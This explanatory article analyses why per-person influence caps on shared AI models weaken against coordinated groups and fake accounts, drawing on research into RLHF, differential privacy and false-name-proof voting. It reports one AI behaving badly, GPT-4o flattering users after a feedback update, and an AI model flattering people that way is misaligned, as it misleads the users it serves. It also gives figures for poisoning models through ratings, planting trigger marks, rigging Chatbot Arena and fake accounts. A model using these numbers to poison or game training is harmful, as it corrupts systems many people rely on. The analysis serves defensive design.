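# How influence caps on a shared AI model weaken against organized groups

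## What an influence cap is and why a group can exceed it

An influence cap limits how much one person or account can change a shared model, which is an AI model whose behaviour depends on input from many people and which serves all of them. Developers tune chatbots on ratings from paid annotators and on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Other systems learn from votes or from data on people's phones. Anyone whose ratings, votes or data go into a shared model is a contributor. A cap guards against one contributor having too much influence over what everyone else receives.

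Most caps limit each contributor separately. A coalition, meaning k contributors who follow a joint plan, can move the model by up to k times what the cap allows one person, even if every contribution stays within the cap. Anyone setting a cap to guard against a campaign therefore needs to check which bounds still rule anything out when k is large.

### How many people's input becomes one model

The best-studied route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Halpern, Micha and colleagues describe it in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). Annotators read a prompt with two candidate responses and pick the better one. The developer uses these picks to fit a reward model, a function r that gives every response a score. The usual method assumes that an annotator prefers response y to response y′ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))), which is one half when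 the scores are equal and approaches 1 as y's lead grows. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for moving far from its starting behaviour.

When annotators disagree, training a reward model on their comparisons amounts to an election. If the model has unlimited comparisons and can give each response any score, it ranks responses by their Borda score, a measure from voting theory. A response's Borda score is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

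Ordinary users can shape a model too. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which nobody had organized. The updated model flattered people and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company attributed the shift to several changes in combination and thought the user feedback had probably amplified it.

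In federated learning, contributors train the model themselves. A server sends the current model to a random selection of devices, each device trains it on local data and sends back the changes, and the server adds them up.

One reason for a cap is that a determined individual can sway a shared model even when many other people contribute. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis*, which tested two small language models, that feedback from one ordinary user could plant false claims that the model then repeated to everyone. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), by Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, shows theoretically that, in the worst case, a single labeler who exaggerates can make the output of an existing RLHF method almost arbitrarily bad. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators and users as voters, some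 of whom may want to steer the model and will act strategically once they understand how it combines their answers.

Privacy is another reason to cap each person's influence, and privacy research supplied much of the mathematics for doing so. If one person's data can barely change a model, the model can reveal little about that person. In *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017) trained language models with a guarantee of this kind for each user, and the models lost negligible accuracy when there were enough users.

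### One contributor and a thousand

Suppose 100,000 contributors each rate a response on a scale from −1 to 1, and the developer tunes the model on the mean rating. One person can move the mean by at most 2/100,000, or 0.00002, by switching from one end of the scale to the other. If k people make that switch together, they can move it by up to 2k/100,000.

| Coalition size k | Share of contributors | Largest shift in the mean |
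|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.00002 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.2 |
| 50,000 | 50% | 1 |

Everyone in the last row stayed within the cap. Each of the 50,000 moved the mean by at most 0.00002, but together they moved it by half the width of the scale. The scale is only 2 wide, so a bound of 2 or more is vacuous, meaning it rules out nothing. The bound for a plain mean reaches 2 only when the coalition includes everybody. Differential privacy's group bounds can become vacuous for much smaller groups because they grow exponentially with k.

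*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) gives the per-person cap a general form. A voting rule is L-Lipschitz resilient if deleting any one voter's scores changes no item's result by more than L, whatever everyone else has submitted. F malicious voters therefore cannot shift a result by more than F·L, because deleting them one at a time moves the result by at most L each time. The straight-line growth in the table is the worst case for any rule with such a cap, and the mean reaches it.

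Recruiting more contributors reduces each person's influence, but not the influence of a coalition that makes up a fixed share of them. The mechanism in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2010) relies on each participant's influence vanishing as the population grows. In the example, individual influence is 2/n, where n is the number of contributors, so it shrinks towards zero as n rises. But one percent of the contributors can together move the mean by 0.02 whether n is 100,000 or 100 million.

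The relevant n may also be much smaller than the number of members. If only 200 of the 100,000 people rated a particular response, one of them can move its mean by 0.01. If no honest person has rated an item, the first malicious voter to rate it sets its score. Allouah and colleagues prove that neither the mean nor the median keeps a fixed cap on influence when people rate only some of the items.

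A shift of 0.02 is probably harmless on a response that everyone loves or hates, but it is enough to reverse the order of two responses whose means differ by 0.01. Later training can also enlarge its effect. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues analyse, the tuned model produces a response with probability proportional to its original probability times e^(βr), where β sets how hard the developer optimizes. If r is the mean rating, adding 0.02 to it raises the odds of that response against any other by about 22 percent at β = 10, and more than sevenfold at β = 100. One person's shift of 0.00002 raises the odds by only 0.2 percent at β = 100. So the designer cannot tell from the rating cap alone how far the model's behaviour can move.

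### Clipping, differential privacy and strategyproofness

Clipping shrinks any contribution larger than a set size C to size C before adding it to the rest. If the contributions are single numbers on the scale above, a submitted 5 counts as 1. Contributions to training are usually vectors, long lists of numbers for how each parameter of the model should change, and there the rule is clip(u, C) = u · min(1, C/‖u‖), where ‖u‖ is the length of the vector u. If C is 2, an update of length 10 shrinks to length 2. Clipping doesn't change an update's direction, so a coalition can combine 1,000 clipped updates that point the same way into a push of length 1,000C.

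The designer also has to decide whether the limit applies to each example or each user. Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) compare clipping per example with clipping per user when tuning large language models. With per-example clipping and no other limit, someone who supplies 500 examples can have up to 500 times the influence allowed for one example. Rameshwar and Tandon (2025), in *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation*, look for the best way to bound each person's contribution to a mean, without the common assumption that everyone supplies the same number of samples.

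Differential privacy is a guarantee about probabilities. Take two datasets d and d′ that differ only in one contributor's data, and a training procedure M that involves some randomness. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ.

Changing one person's data can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance δ, so a smaller ε means a tighter cap. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, an outcome that had a 10 percent chance can rise to at most about 11.05 percent.

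Training procedures usually get this guarantee by clipping and then adding noise. In the standard method for federated learning, which *DP-LAC* (2026) summarizes, the server clips each device's update to a maximum length C, sums the updates, and adds random noise whose standard deviation is C times a chosen multiplier. Because the noise is scaled to one person's largest contribution, it may not hide the combined contribution of a group. In the rating example, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the mean gives an ε of about 0.1 at δ = 0.00001, by the usual formula for Gaussian noise. This noise hides one contributor's effect of 0.00002, which is a fiftieth of the standard deviation, but a coalition of 1,000 moves the mean by 0.02, which is twenty times the standard deviation and easy to see.

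The same thing happens with text instead of ratings in a released model. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) presents a one-billion-parameter Google language model trained with ε ≤ 2.0 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). If a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model essentially cannot supply it, but if many sequences contain the fact, it generally can. This is desirable in a language model, but it also means that this kind of cap cannot stop a campaign that repeats its message across many sequences. Sinha and McKenna add that protection per user would be better where the data map clearly onto users.

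A rule is strategyproof if no single contributor can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The mean fails this test because a contributor who wants a result of 0.2 but expects 0.1 does best to report 1. The median passes in this case because a report of 0.2 is already above the median, so raising it to 1 doesn't change the result.

A strategyproof rule need not cap anybody's influence. If the model always followed one chosen labeler's preferences, nobody would have a reason to lie, but that labeler would decide everything. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this fact to show that, with n labelers, any strategyproof RLHF method can end up with as little as 1/n of the best achievable average benefit. They also find that existing methods are open to manipulation. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) qualifies that second finding. If labelers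 can choose only which response they favour, not how often they favour it, RLHF approaches a strategyproof voting rule in the limit.

A small enough influence weakens the motive to lie. Pai and Roth (2013), in *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, show that under differential privacy with δ = 0 and ε no greater than 1, a contributor whose benefit runs from 0 to 1 can gain at most 2ε by misreporting. Honesty also gains them almost nothing, since every possible report leads to nearly the same outcome. The limit on gains from lying extends to coalitions, but it rises with the coalition's size, k. Pai and Roth point out that strategyproof rules in general offer no guarantee against collusion. A rule that holds even when contributors misreport together is called group strategyproof, which is a much stronger requirement.

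### Three kinds of group

A thousand matching ratings move the mean by 0.02 whoever sends them. The remedies depend a great deal on who did.

Some groups consist of real people who organize openly. *Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2026) studies collectives of users or workers who agree to alter their data to steer a model. In its example, job applicants all put the same formatting tag in their résumés so that a skill-profiling system will link the tag to a skill they want credited. Each applicant is a separate person using the one share of influence that the cap allows. It is far from obvious that a designer should want to stop them. In the paper's experiments, stricter privacy settings meant that a collective needed more members to succeed, but the firm could not shut collectives out without making its model less accurate.

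Others coordinate covertly or for pay. Allouah and colleagues point to the troll farms that private and public actors use to fabricate activity on social media. A hired rater with a single account is a real person and would pass any identity check, so a cap per person limits that rater no more than it limits a volunteer. Identifying paid raters requires other evidence, perhaps ratings that agree more closely than independent ratings would. This evidence is hard to use because people who simply share an opinion also agree closely.

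In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many contributors by running many accounts. Allouah and colleagues cite Facebook's removal of 15 billion fake accounts in two years. Here the cap fails even against an individual, because a person with 1,000 accounts has 1,000 times the intended influence. *Solidago* (2022), the scoring system for the collaborative platform Tournesol, instead makes a contributor's maximum influence proportional to their voting right, so splitting one right across 1,000 accounts gains nothing. The attack works only if each new account brings a new voting right, so the defence depends on how the platform assigns those rights.

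Real campaigns can mix these types. If 200 paid recruits run five accounts each, their 1,000 accounts could produce a shift of 0.02. A perfect check that each person holds only one account would leave each recruit with one account and cut the possible shift to about 0.004.

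## Choosing the size of group a cap must withstand

To set a cap against organized campaigns, a designer has to choose k, the size of the largest coalition whose influence should stay tolerable. Setting k too low leaves the model open to serious campaigns, while setting it too high requires a cap so tight that honest contributors can hardly teach the model anything. Experiments with coordinated groups are a good starting point for choosing k because they show how many people it took to change a model or a ranking.

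### How many people it takes to plant an association

Most later work builds on a framework from Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*. A firm trains a classifier, a model that assigns labels to inputs, on one data point per person. A share α of those people form a coalition and alter their data by an agreed rule, while everyone else behaves as usual. The firm therefore trains on the mixture

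P = αP* + (1 − α)P₀,

where P₀ is the distribution of ordinary data and P* is the distribution of the coalition's altered data.

Such a coalition may try to plant a signal, so that the classifier gives a chosen label to any input that carries a chosen mark, such as an odd piece of formatting. Members add the mark to their own data and, where they can, switch the label to the chosen one. Success, S(α), is the share of ordinary inputs that receive the chosen label once someone adds the mark. The critical mass for a target S* is the smallest α at which some strategy reaches S*.

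The critical mass depends mostly on how rare the mark is. An ideal classifier gives each input the label that most often goes with it in the data. If almost nobody else uses the mark, the coalition's examples outnumber the ordinary ones that carry it, however small the coalition is overall. Let ξ be the share of ordinary data that carries the mark. Even if ordinary data always pair the mark with some other label, an ideal classifier gives the coalition

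S(α) ≥ 1 − ξ(1 − α)/α,

so the critical mass is at most ξ/(1 − S* + ξ). For 90 percent success that is roughly ten times ξ. Coalitions that cannot change labels need more people, because only members who already have the chosen label can help.

| Ordinary data carrying the mark | Coalition that suffices, changing data and labels | Coalition that suffices, changing data only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.09% |
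| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 9% | 90% |

The table uses the formulas of Hardt and colleagues with success set at 90 percent. The last column also assumes that any ordinary input has at least a 10 percent chance of carrying the chosen label.

For rare marks, the number of coordinated people needed doesn't depend on the total number of contributors. If 3 people in 100,000 use a phrase, about 30 coordinated people are enough to attach a label to it. If the population grows to a million and only 3 people use the phrase, about 30 are still enough. But these formulas only show when a coalition is sure to succeed. A smaller one might also succeed, so a designer can't treat coalitions below the critical mass in the table as harmless.

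Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on almost 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform. They trained a small language model more than 2,000 times to tag each résumé with IT skills. Coalition members inserted an unusual dash every 20 words. When they could also change the label, they controlled the model's output with well under 0.5 percent of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. When they could change only the text, they needed about 10 percent of the résumés that already had the target skill, which was between 1 and 5 percent of the whole dataset, depending on the skill. Even then, they could not reliably make the skill the model's top prediction. Longer training helped the coalition. Each person supplied one résumé, so a limit of one example per person would not have stopped them.

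Coalitions need more people to achieve broader aims. Suppose a coalition wants the classifier to ignore some feature, such as a demographic detail, and removing that feature changes label probabilities by 0.05 on average. For an ideal classifier, the formula guarantees 90 percent success only if the coalition includes at least half the population. For a coalition that wants to move a whole model to a new setting, a share of a/(a + b) is enough in simple (convex) models. Here a is the average pull of ordinary data away from the coalition's target, and b is the average pull that the coalition's data can exert towards it. A cap limits b. If a is 0.1 and a cap cuts b from 1 to 0.5 without affecting ordinary data, the share rises from 9 to 17 percent.

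### Careless members and rival groups

Real groups make mistakes, so *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) repeated the résumé experiment with members who inserted the wrong character or put it in the wrong places. With 0.5 percent of people taking part, errors in both text and labels cut success from nearly 100 percent to below 60 percent. A coalition of 0.25 percent in which a tenth of members made errors did better than one twice as large in which 40 percent made them. Errors in the text alone did much less damage at that size, and larger coalitions could tolerate more of them.

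A volunteer campaign that shares instructions on a forum may therefore need more people than the table shows. One operator running many accounts with software would make few such errors, so it seems unwise to lower k on the assumption that attackers will make them.

Rival groups can also get in each other's way. Karan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which two coalitions used the same mark for different labels and both largely failed. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, worked out how much of a coalition's guaranteed success such a clash removes. For an ideal classifier the loss is at most

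ξ′ × (combined size of groups that want other labels) / (the coalition's own size),

where ξ′ is the largest share of any other group's altered data that carries this coalition's mark. If a coalition of 0.5 percent faces rivals who total 1 percent, and a fifth of the rivals' data carries its mark, the guarantee falls by 0.4. If the other groups want the same label, it loses nothing.

*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) extended this to finite datasets, with bounds that each group can compute while knowing only part of what the others are doing. The bounds held for classifiers trained on synthetic and US Census data. They also allow for groups that strengthen one another by attaching the same label to the same mark. k should therefore cover all the groups that might push in the same direction, even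 if they have never spoken to each other. Groups with unrelated marks do not strengthen one another in this way, but each can succeed separately with its own small membership.

### Votes on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors enter a prompt, see responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by fitting scores to the votes, using the same logistic formula as an RLHF reward model. It is a leaderboard, not a shared model, but it shows how many votes it takes to move such scores.

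Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, simulated an attack on an offline copy of a leaderboard, built from about 1.7 million real votes. The simulated attacker could recognize the target model's responses 95 percent of the time and voted only when that model seemed to be present. Raising the 129th-ranked model four places took 381 votes, while raising the fifth-ranked model to first took 3,127. The lower-ranked model started with only 2,443 votes and the higher-ranked one with 47,703, which helps explain the gap. The two attacks amount to about 0.02 and 0.2 percent of all 1.7 million votes.

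The attacker needed far more encounters than votes, because the site chooses which models appear. Getting 381 useful votes took about 24,000 encounters, and getting 3,127 took about 206,000. Dividing these totals by a limit on encounters per account gives the group size. With a limit of 100, the attacks would need about 240 and 2,060 accounts.

A better strategy needs far fewer votes. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) also simulated attacks offline, using about 1.7 million historical votes on 129 models. Chatbot Arena fits all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can change the target's rank. The simulated attacker therefore voted in every matchup, whether or not the target appeared, and a few hundred rigged votes were enough to improve some models' rankings. In one demonstration, about 27,000 new votes in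 the usual pattern raised a model one place, while rigging raised it 15.

Min and colleagues count every encounter as a vote, so their hundreds of votes should be compared with the tens of thousands of encounters in the other study, not with its 381 votes. At 100 encounters per account, 500 votes would take five accounts. An estimate of k based on one known attack can therefore greatly understate the risk.

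The site already had bot detection, rate limits and checks for malicious users when Huang and colleagues reported the weakness to it in August 2024. It then began adding logins and CAPTCHAs with their help. Its operators said at the time that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the rankings. Huang and colleagues expected the defences to make attacks much more expensive, but thought it almost impossible to stop a rich attacker who hires many real people to vote.

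### One user with hundreds of ratings

Ratings used to train a model can change its factual answers, not just the order of a list. Hillel and colleagues mixed 200 ratings from a simulated malicious user with 1,800 ordinary ones and trained a seven-billion-parameter model on them. The user could choose prompts and ratings but could not write the model's responses. Before training, the model picked a false statement about an invented animal in 5 percent of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards, it did so in 51 to 65 percent, depending on how the user worded the prompts.

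The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share. In a test with false financial news, a model trained on 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones chose the false answer 73 percent of the time, up from 34 percent before training. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary ratings do little to cancel a consistent push on one topic because they are about other things. This fits the formula for rare marks, in which only the ordinary data that carries the mark counteracts the coalition's influence.

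The effect was weaker when the model had to write its own answers. It usually reverted to what it had learned earlier, and even when 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were malicious, only 16 percent of its answers contained the false claims. It was easier to make the model write insecure code. With 200 malicious ratings, it did so in 60 percent of open-ended coding tasks.

The system lacked a limit on how many ratings one user could contribute. Limiting the size of each rating would not have helped, since every one was an ordinary thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The 100 ratings that shifted the financial answers would take ten people under a limit of ten ratings per user and 100 people under a limit of one, which is still a small group in a system with 10,000 contributors.

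### What organized operators field today

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two covert campaigns whose operators used ChatGPT. The Iranian campaign relied on seven fake Western journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The Russian one ran a sham research centre in Latin America. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the centre's local staff produced much of its published research themselves but apparently did not know whom they were working for. Such staff could honestly deny being part of a campaign.

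Fake institutions seem to be a common tool. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of accounts from Russia that promoted a self-described expert community and that OpenAI banned in August. Operators are also trying to save labour. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several social media platforms. When operators use such code, the number of accounts in a campaign is a poor measure of the number of people behind it.

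These campaigns targeted readers, not the training of a model. DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of such campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains in question. The campaigns are still a useful guide to what organized operators can put together. Seven fake identities with one rating each would move the mean rating of 100,000 contributors by a negligible 0.00014. Without a limit per user, the same seven could submit 200 ratings each, or 1,400 in all, many more than Hillel and colleagues needed.

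Web articles can also reach a model when its developer collects them for training or when the model searches the web while answering. These articles aren't tied to contributor accounts, so a cap on ratings doesn't limit their influence. A designer concerned about that influence needs separate limits on sources.

### Setting k

To choose k, a designer can start by deciding how much harm users should have to tolerate. In the earlier example of 100,000 people rating responses from −1 to 1, suppose a company wants the model to favour its product, and the designer decides to tolerate a shift of at most 0.03 in the relevant response's mean rating. Each person can shift that mean by up to 0.00002, so the system can withstand a group of 1,500. For planted claims and other effects that no simple formula covers, the designer can use a test copy of the model to find how many ratings cause harm, then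 divide by the number each person may submit.

The next size to consider is the largest group a campaign could afford. If success is worth $20,000 to the company and each participant costs $10 in pay, accounts and organizing, it can hire up to 2,000 people. The cost per participant depends heavily on how hard it is to open an extra account.

Volunteers need a separate estimate because they may join without being paid. In a simple model from Hardt and colleagues, a member gets a benefit equal to the coalition's success S, an outsider with the same interest gets a fraction γ of that benefit, and joining costs c. Joining is worthwhile once S exceeds c/(1 − γ). If c is 0.2 and outsiders get half the benefit, the threshold is 0.4. An organizer can therefore stop paying people once the campaign is more than 40 percent successful, because everyone who shares the interest then has a reason to join.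 Where many people stand to gain, such as sellers or fans, the designer should estimate the group's size by counting them rather than by looking at the organizer's budget.

Past campaigns provide a check on these estimates. If 600 volunteers once coordinated on a similar platform and might side with the company, k rises to 2,600. The largest recorded campaign should be treated as a minimum, because larger ones may have gone unnoticed. It is sensible to add a further margin, because a cleverer strategy sharply reduced the effort required in the Chatbot Arena results.

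In this example the system fails even without a margin, because a coalition of 2,600 can shift the mean by 0.052 and the limit is 0.03. The designer could raise the cost of taking part to a little over $22 per person, which would limit the company to fewer than 900 recruits on top of the 600 volunteers. Attracting about 75,000 more honest contributors would also bring the shift below 0.03, if they rate the response in question. If neither is realistic, ratings should not decide what the model recommends. They could still shape its tone, where a shift of 0.05 does less harm and a smaller k is enough.

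## Making each account stand for one person

Most caps limit accounts, because platforms can observe accounts but not the people behind them. In a Sybil attack, someone with 50 accounts gets 50 times the intended influence. If a training procedure guarantees differential privacy for each account, this person is covered only by the weaker guarantee for a group of 50. The coalition size k is therefore the number of accounts, not people, until the designer can tell which accounts belong to the same person.

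Many web services require only a valid email address to open an account, as Conitzer and Yokoo (2010) point out in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, and one person can create many addresses. With enough accounts, that person can push an average or median rating to almost any value. If 100 honest people have rated a response, an attacker with 101 accounts can set its median rating regardless of how they voted.

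### Why a platform needs a trusted authority

A platform cannot ensure by itself that each account stands for one person. Douceur proved in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that one party can always pose as several unless a trusted authority vouches for each participant or some very unrealistic conditions hold. The proof is about networks of computers that store or process data for one another, but the reasoning applies to any system whose only information about participants comes from the messages they send.

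Without an authority, a platform can test newcomers itself. The test has to be something one party can't do twice at once, such as a puzzle that uses up computing time. If the puzzle keeps a cheap phone busy for a minute, an attacker whose server is 1,000 times as fast can open 1,000 accounts in that minute. A harder puzzle doesn't help, because the owner of the cheap phone has to solve it too. The platform would also have to test everybody at the same moment. Otherwise, the attacker can solve puzzles one after another on the same machine and open an unlimited number of accounts.

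The alternative is to let existing members vouch for new ones. If a newcomer needs three vouchers, an attacker who gets three accounts accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. Unless all the members run their tests at the same time, an attacker with only enough computing power for one identity can also show a different identity to each group of three members. In a system with 100,000 honest members, the attacker can get 33,333 identities accepted this way.

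Douceur argues that preventing one person from holding many accounts without a central authority would require three conditions. Participants would need nearly equal resources, everyone would have to test everyone else at the same time, and each account would need more participants to vouch for it than there are dishonest participants in the whole system. People who rate a chatbot's responses don't meet the first two conditions, because they own anything from an old phone to a rack of servers and join over a period of years.

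Some platforms rely on an authority without realizing it. A limit on accounts per internet address, for example, depends on the bodies that hand out addresses, and a change in how they do so can break the limit without anyone noticing. Conitzer and Yokoo note that such limits are also loose, because many people may share one address.

Appointing an authority to certify identities shifts the work of checking them to that authority. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that researchers cited trusted certification most often as a remedy, but that Douceur had not explained how the authority should make sure each person gets only one identity. In practice, somebody has to check by hand or in person, and the authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

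### Voting rules that make extra accounts useless

A designer might instead let people open as many accounts as they like and choose a rule under which the extra ones never help. Such a rule is called false-name-proof. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara introduced the idea in 2004 for auctions, where a bidder can gain by posing as two. Conitzer and Yokoo give an example in which Bob bids $100 for a pair of items and Alice bids $80. Each winner pays the smallest bid that would still have won. Alice loses if she bids under one name, but if she poses as two people who each bid $80 for a different item, she wins both and pays $20 for each.

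In votes, the requirement turns out to be crippling. Take a vote between two options, A and B. Majority rule fails, because a lone supporter of A who faces two supporters of B can open two more accounts and win. The following rule does work: if every vote is for the same option, that option wins, and otherwise a fair coin decides. For a supporter of A, there are three cases:

- If nobody else votes for B, one honest vote makes A win.
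- If others have voted for both options, the coin decides whatever this person does.
- If others have voted only for B, one vote for A forces a coin flip, and more votes add nothing.

The price is that if 100 people prefer A and one prefers B, A still wins only half the time.

No other rule that treats the options alike can do better. With one vote on each side, A's chance must be 50 percent. If a second vote for A raised that chance, A's lone supporter would gain by opening a second account. So A's chance must stay at 50 percent when the vote is two to one and, by the same argument, when it is three to one, and so on up to 100 to one.

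Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, extended this to any number of options. The theorem covers rules that treat all options alike and under which nobody gains by casting extra votes or by staying away. Every such rule has a fixed probability, possibly zero, of ignoring the votes and picking an option at random. Otherwise, it draws two options at random, picks one if every voter prefers it to the other, and flips a coin between them if voters disagree. Suppose 100,000 people submit the same ranking of ten candidate responses. Their favourite wins at most one time in five, because it has to be in the random pair. If one more account submits the opposite ranking, each response wins one time in ten, as if nobody had voted.

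Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, asked whether a milder requirement would allow more voting rules. In their version, extra accounts may only repeat their owner's honest vote. A repeated vote must not help the owner, or people would open extra accounts, and it must not hurt the owner, or a person who shared that opinion would do better not to vote. So it can't change the result. The rule can respond to which opinions exist but not to how many people hold them, and no such rule can treat all the options alike without using chance.

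Earlier work by Fioravanti and Massó describes an exception. If voters choose a set of items and judge each item on its own merits, a false-name-proof rule can include every item that gets at least one vote, or only items that everybody votes for. If users voted this way on a list of topics that a model should refuse to discuss, a single account could either put any topic on the list or keep any topic off it, depending on the rule. Neither would be acceptable for a model with many users.

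Averages, medians and Borda scores all depend on how many people hold each view, so a designer who uses them has to make extra accounts hard to create or find out who controls each account.

### The price of an identity

Even a modest price can rescue voting from people who act alone. In Wagman and Conitzer's *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (2008), each person casts one vote for free and pays c for every further vote, where c is a fraction of what winning is worth to that person. If A is ahead and both options have at least one vote, the best rule picks A with probability

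min{1, 1/2 + c × (A's lead in votes)}.

An extra vote raises A's chance of winning by at most c, so a voter's expected gain from buying another account never exceeds its price. If winning is worth $100 to a voter and another account costs $1, c is 0.01 and A is certain to win once it leads by 50 votes. As the number of voters grows, close results become rare and the rule almost always agrees with an honest majority vote.

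Coalitions undo this result, because one extra vote benefits every member. Suppose two people want A, two want B, and c is 0.15. If A's supporters buy one extra vote each, A's chance rises from 50 to 80 percent, so each of them gains 0.3 and pays 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer also worked out the best rule that withstands coalitions of any size, but votes affect its outcome much less. With c at 0.15, a lead of five votes to two gives A a 66 percent chance, down from 95. If c is 0.1 and A's support is between a third and two thirds, this rule picks the less popular option at least 40 percent of the time in very large electorates.

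For a shared model tuned on average ratings, a designer can do a simpler calculation. An attack is worthwhile if the price of an identity times the number of identities needed is less than the value of the change. If n people have rated a response and the mean is μ, the number of new accounts that must give it the top rating of 1 to raise the mean by s is

m = ns / (1 − μ − s).

With 100,000 ratings, a mean of 0 and a shift of 0.03, m is about 3,093. The earlier figure of 1,500 assumed existing contributors who switch from −1 to 1, which moves the mean about twice as far as a new rating of 1. If the shift is worth $20,000 to a company, the attack is profitable when an identity costs less than about $6.50. The prices in this table are illustrative.

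| Price of one identity | Cost of raising the mean by 0.03 | Rise that $20,000 can buy |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $309 | 0.67 |
| $1 | $3,093 | 0.17 |
| $10 | $30,930 | 0.02 |
| $50 | $154,650 | 0.004 |

The cost per campaign falls if the attacker reuses accounts. At $10 an account, an operator who works for ten clients with one set of 3,093 accounts spends about $3,100 per client. Detecting and banning accounts helps mainly by forcing the operator to buy new ones.

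A response with few ratings looks much more vulnerable. If only 200 people have rated it, seven accounts are enough for a shift of 0.03, and the attack is profitable unless each account costs more than about $2,900. Identity checks are unlikely to push the price that high. These responses need other protection, such as giving ratings little effect until many people have rated the response.

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) argues that charging everyone a fee weighs most heavily on people with low incomes and fails to deter the most profitable abuse. A fee can also drive away the honest raters who dilute an attack. If half of the 100,000 honest raters leave, an attacker needs only about 1,550 accounts, and the price that makes the attack unprofitable doubles to about $13.

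### Ways to check that people are distinct

CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software, have never shown that each account belongs to a different person. One person can open several accounts by solving several CAPTCHAs by hand, and AI systems can now solve them too.

**Phone numbers.** A platform can text a user a code to confirm that they can receive messages at a given number. X, for example, requires a verified phone number from people who write and rate Community Notes, its crowd-written notes on posts. The check is cheap and excludes relatively few people, though it shuts out anyone without a phone, and services that are given the same number can use it to link a person's activity. The main weakness is that numbers are easy to get. Adler and colleagues point to services that supply virtual numbers, and conclude that phone checks raise the cost of deception but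 don't establish that two users are different people.

**Government identity.** A passport or national identity number is much harder to get twice. A platform that records the number can refuse a second account, but it then knows who gave each rating. Conitzer and Yokoo expected that requiring something like a social security number would cause most online services to fail, because users are so reluctant to provide it. People without identity documents cannot take part, and critics of a government may prefer not to.

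Checking documents online is also less reliable than it sounds. Platforms often ask for a selfie with a matching driving licence, and Adler and colleagues report that AI tools can fake such pictures. Attackers can also buy photographs of real people holding up their passports, so a platform that checks only the picture can verify someone who knows nothing about the account.

**Biometrics.** An iris or face scan can show whoever runs the scanner that a person has not enrolled before. It requires no papers, so it can include people whom a document check would exclude, but they must visit a scanner if the operator wants to be sure that a living person is present. People may also worry about leaks, because they cannot replace their irises if a scan is leaked.

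Checking for duplicates also becomes harder as the system grows, because the operator has to compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. If scans from two different people matched by accident once in a billion comparisons, a newcomer compared with 18 million records would have a 1.8 percent chance of being wrongly rejected. Requiring a closer match before rejecting anyone would turn away fewer honest people but let more people enrol twice.

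**Social graphs.** A platform can check whether an account belongs to a real, separate person by looking at its connections to other members. An attacker can create thousands of accounts and link them to one another, but has trouble persuading real members to link to them. The fake accounts therefore form a cluster with unusually few links to the rest of the network, and the platform can limit how many accounts it accepts from that cluster. This method needs no documents, but the platform has to know who is connected to whom, and honest newcomers with few contacts look suspicious. Conitzer and Yokoo see it as a way to stop someone from getting a very large number of identities, but warn that a few false names may be enough to gain an advantage in a vote. An organized group of real people can also defeat this method more easily, because each member can give fake accounts links that look honest.

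Checks like these usually lower the number of accounts per person, but not to exactly one. *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections* therefore treats each voter's number of accounts as random, with a distribution that the platform can influence through its choice of checks. Extra accounts skew the result when one side has more per person than the other. If 52 percent of people prefer B and hold one account each, while the 48 percent who prefer A hold 1.1 on average, A wins by 52.8 to 52.

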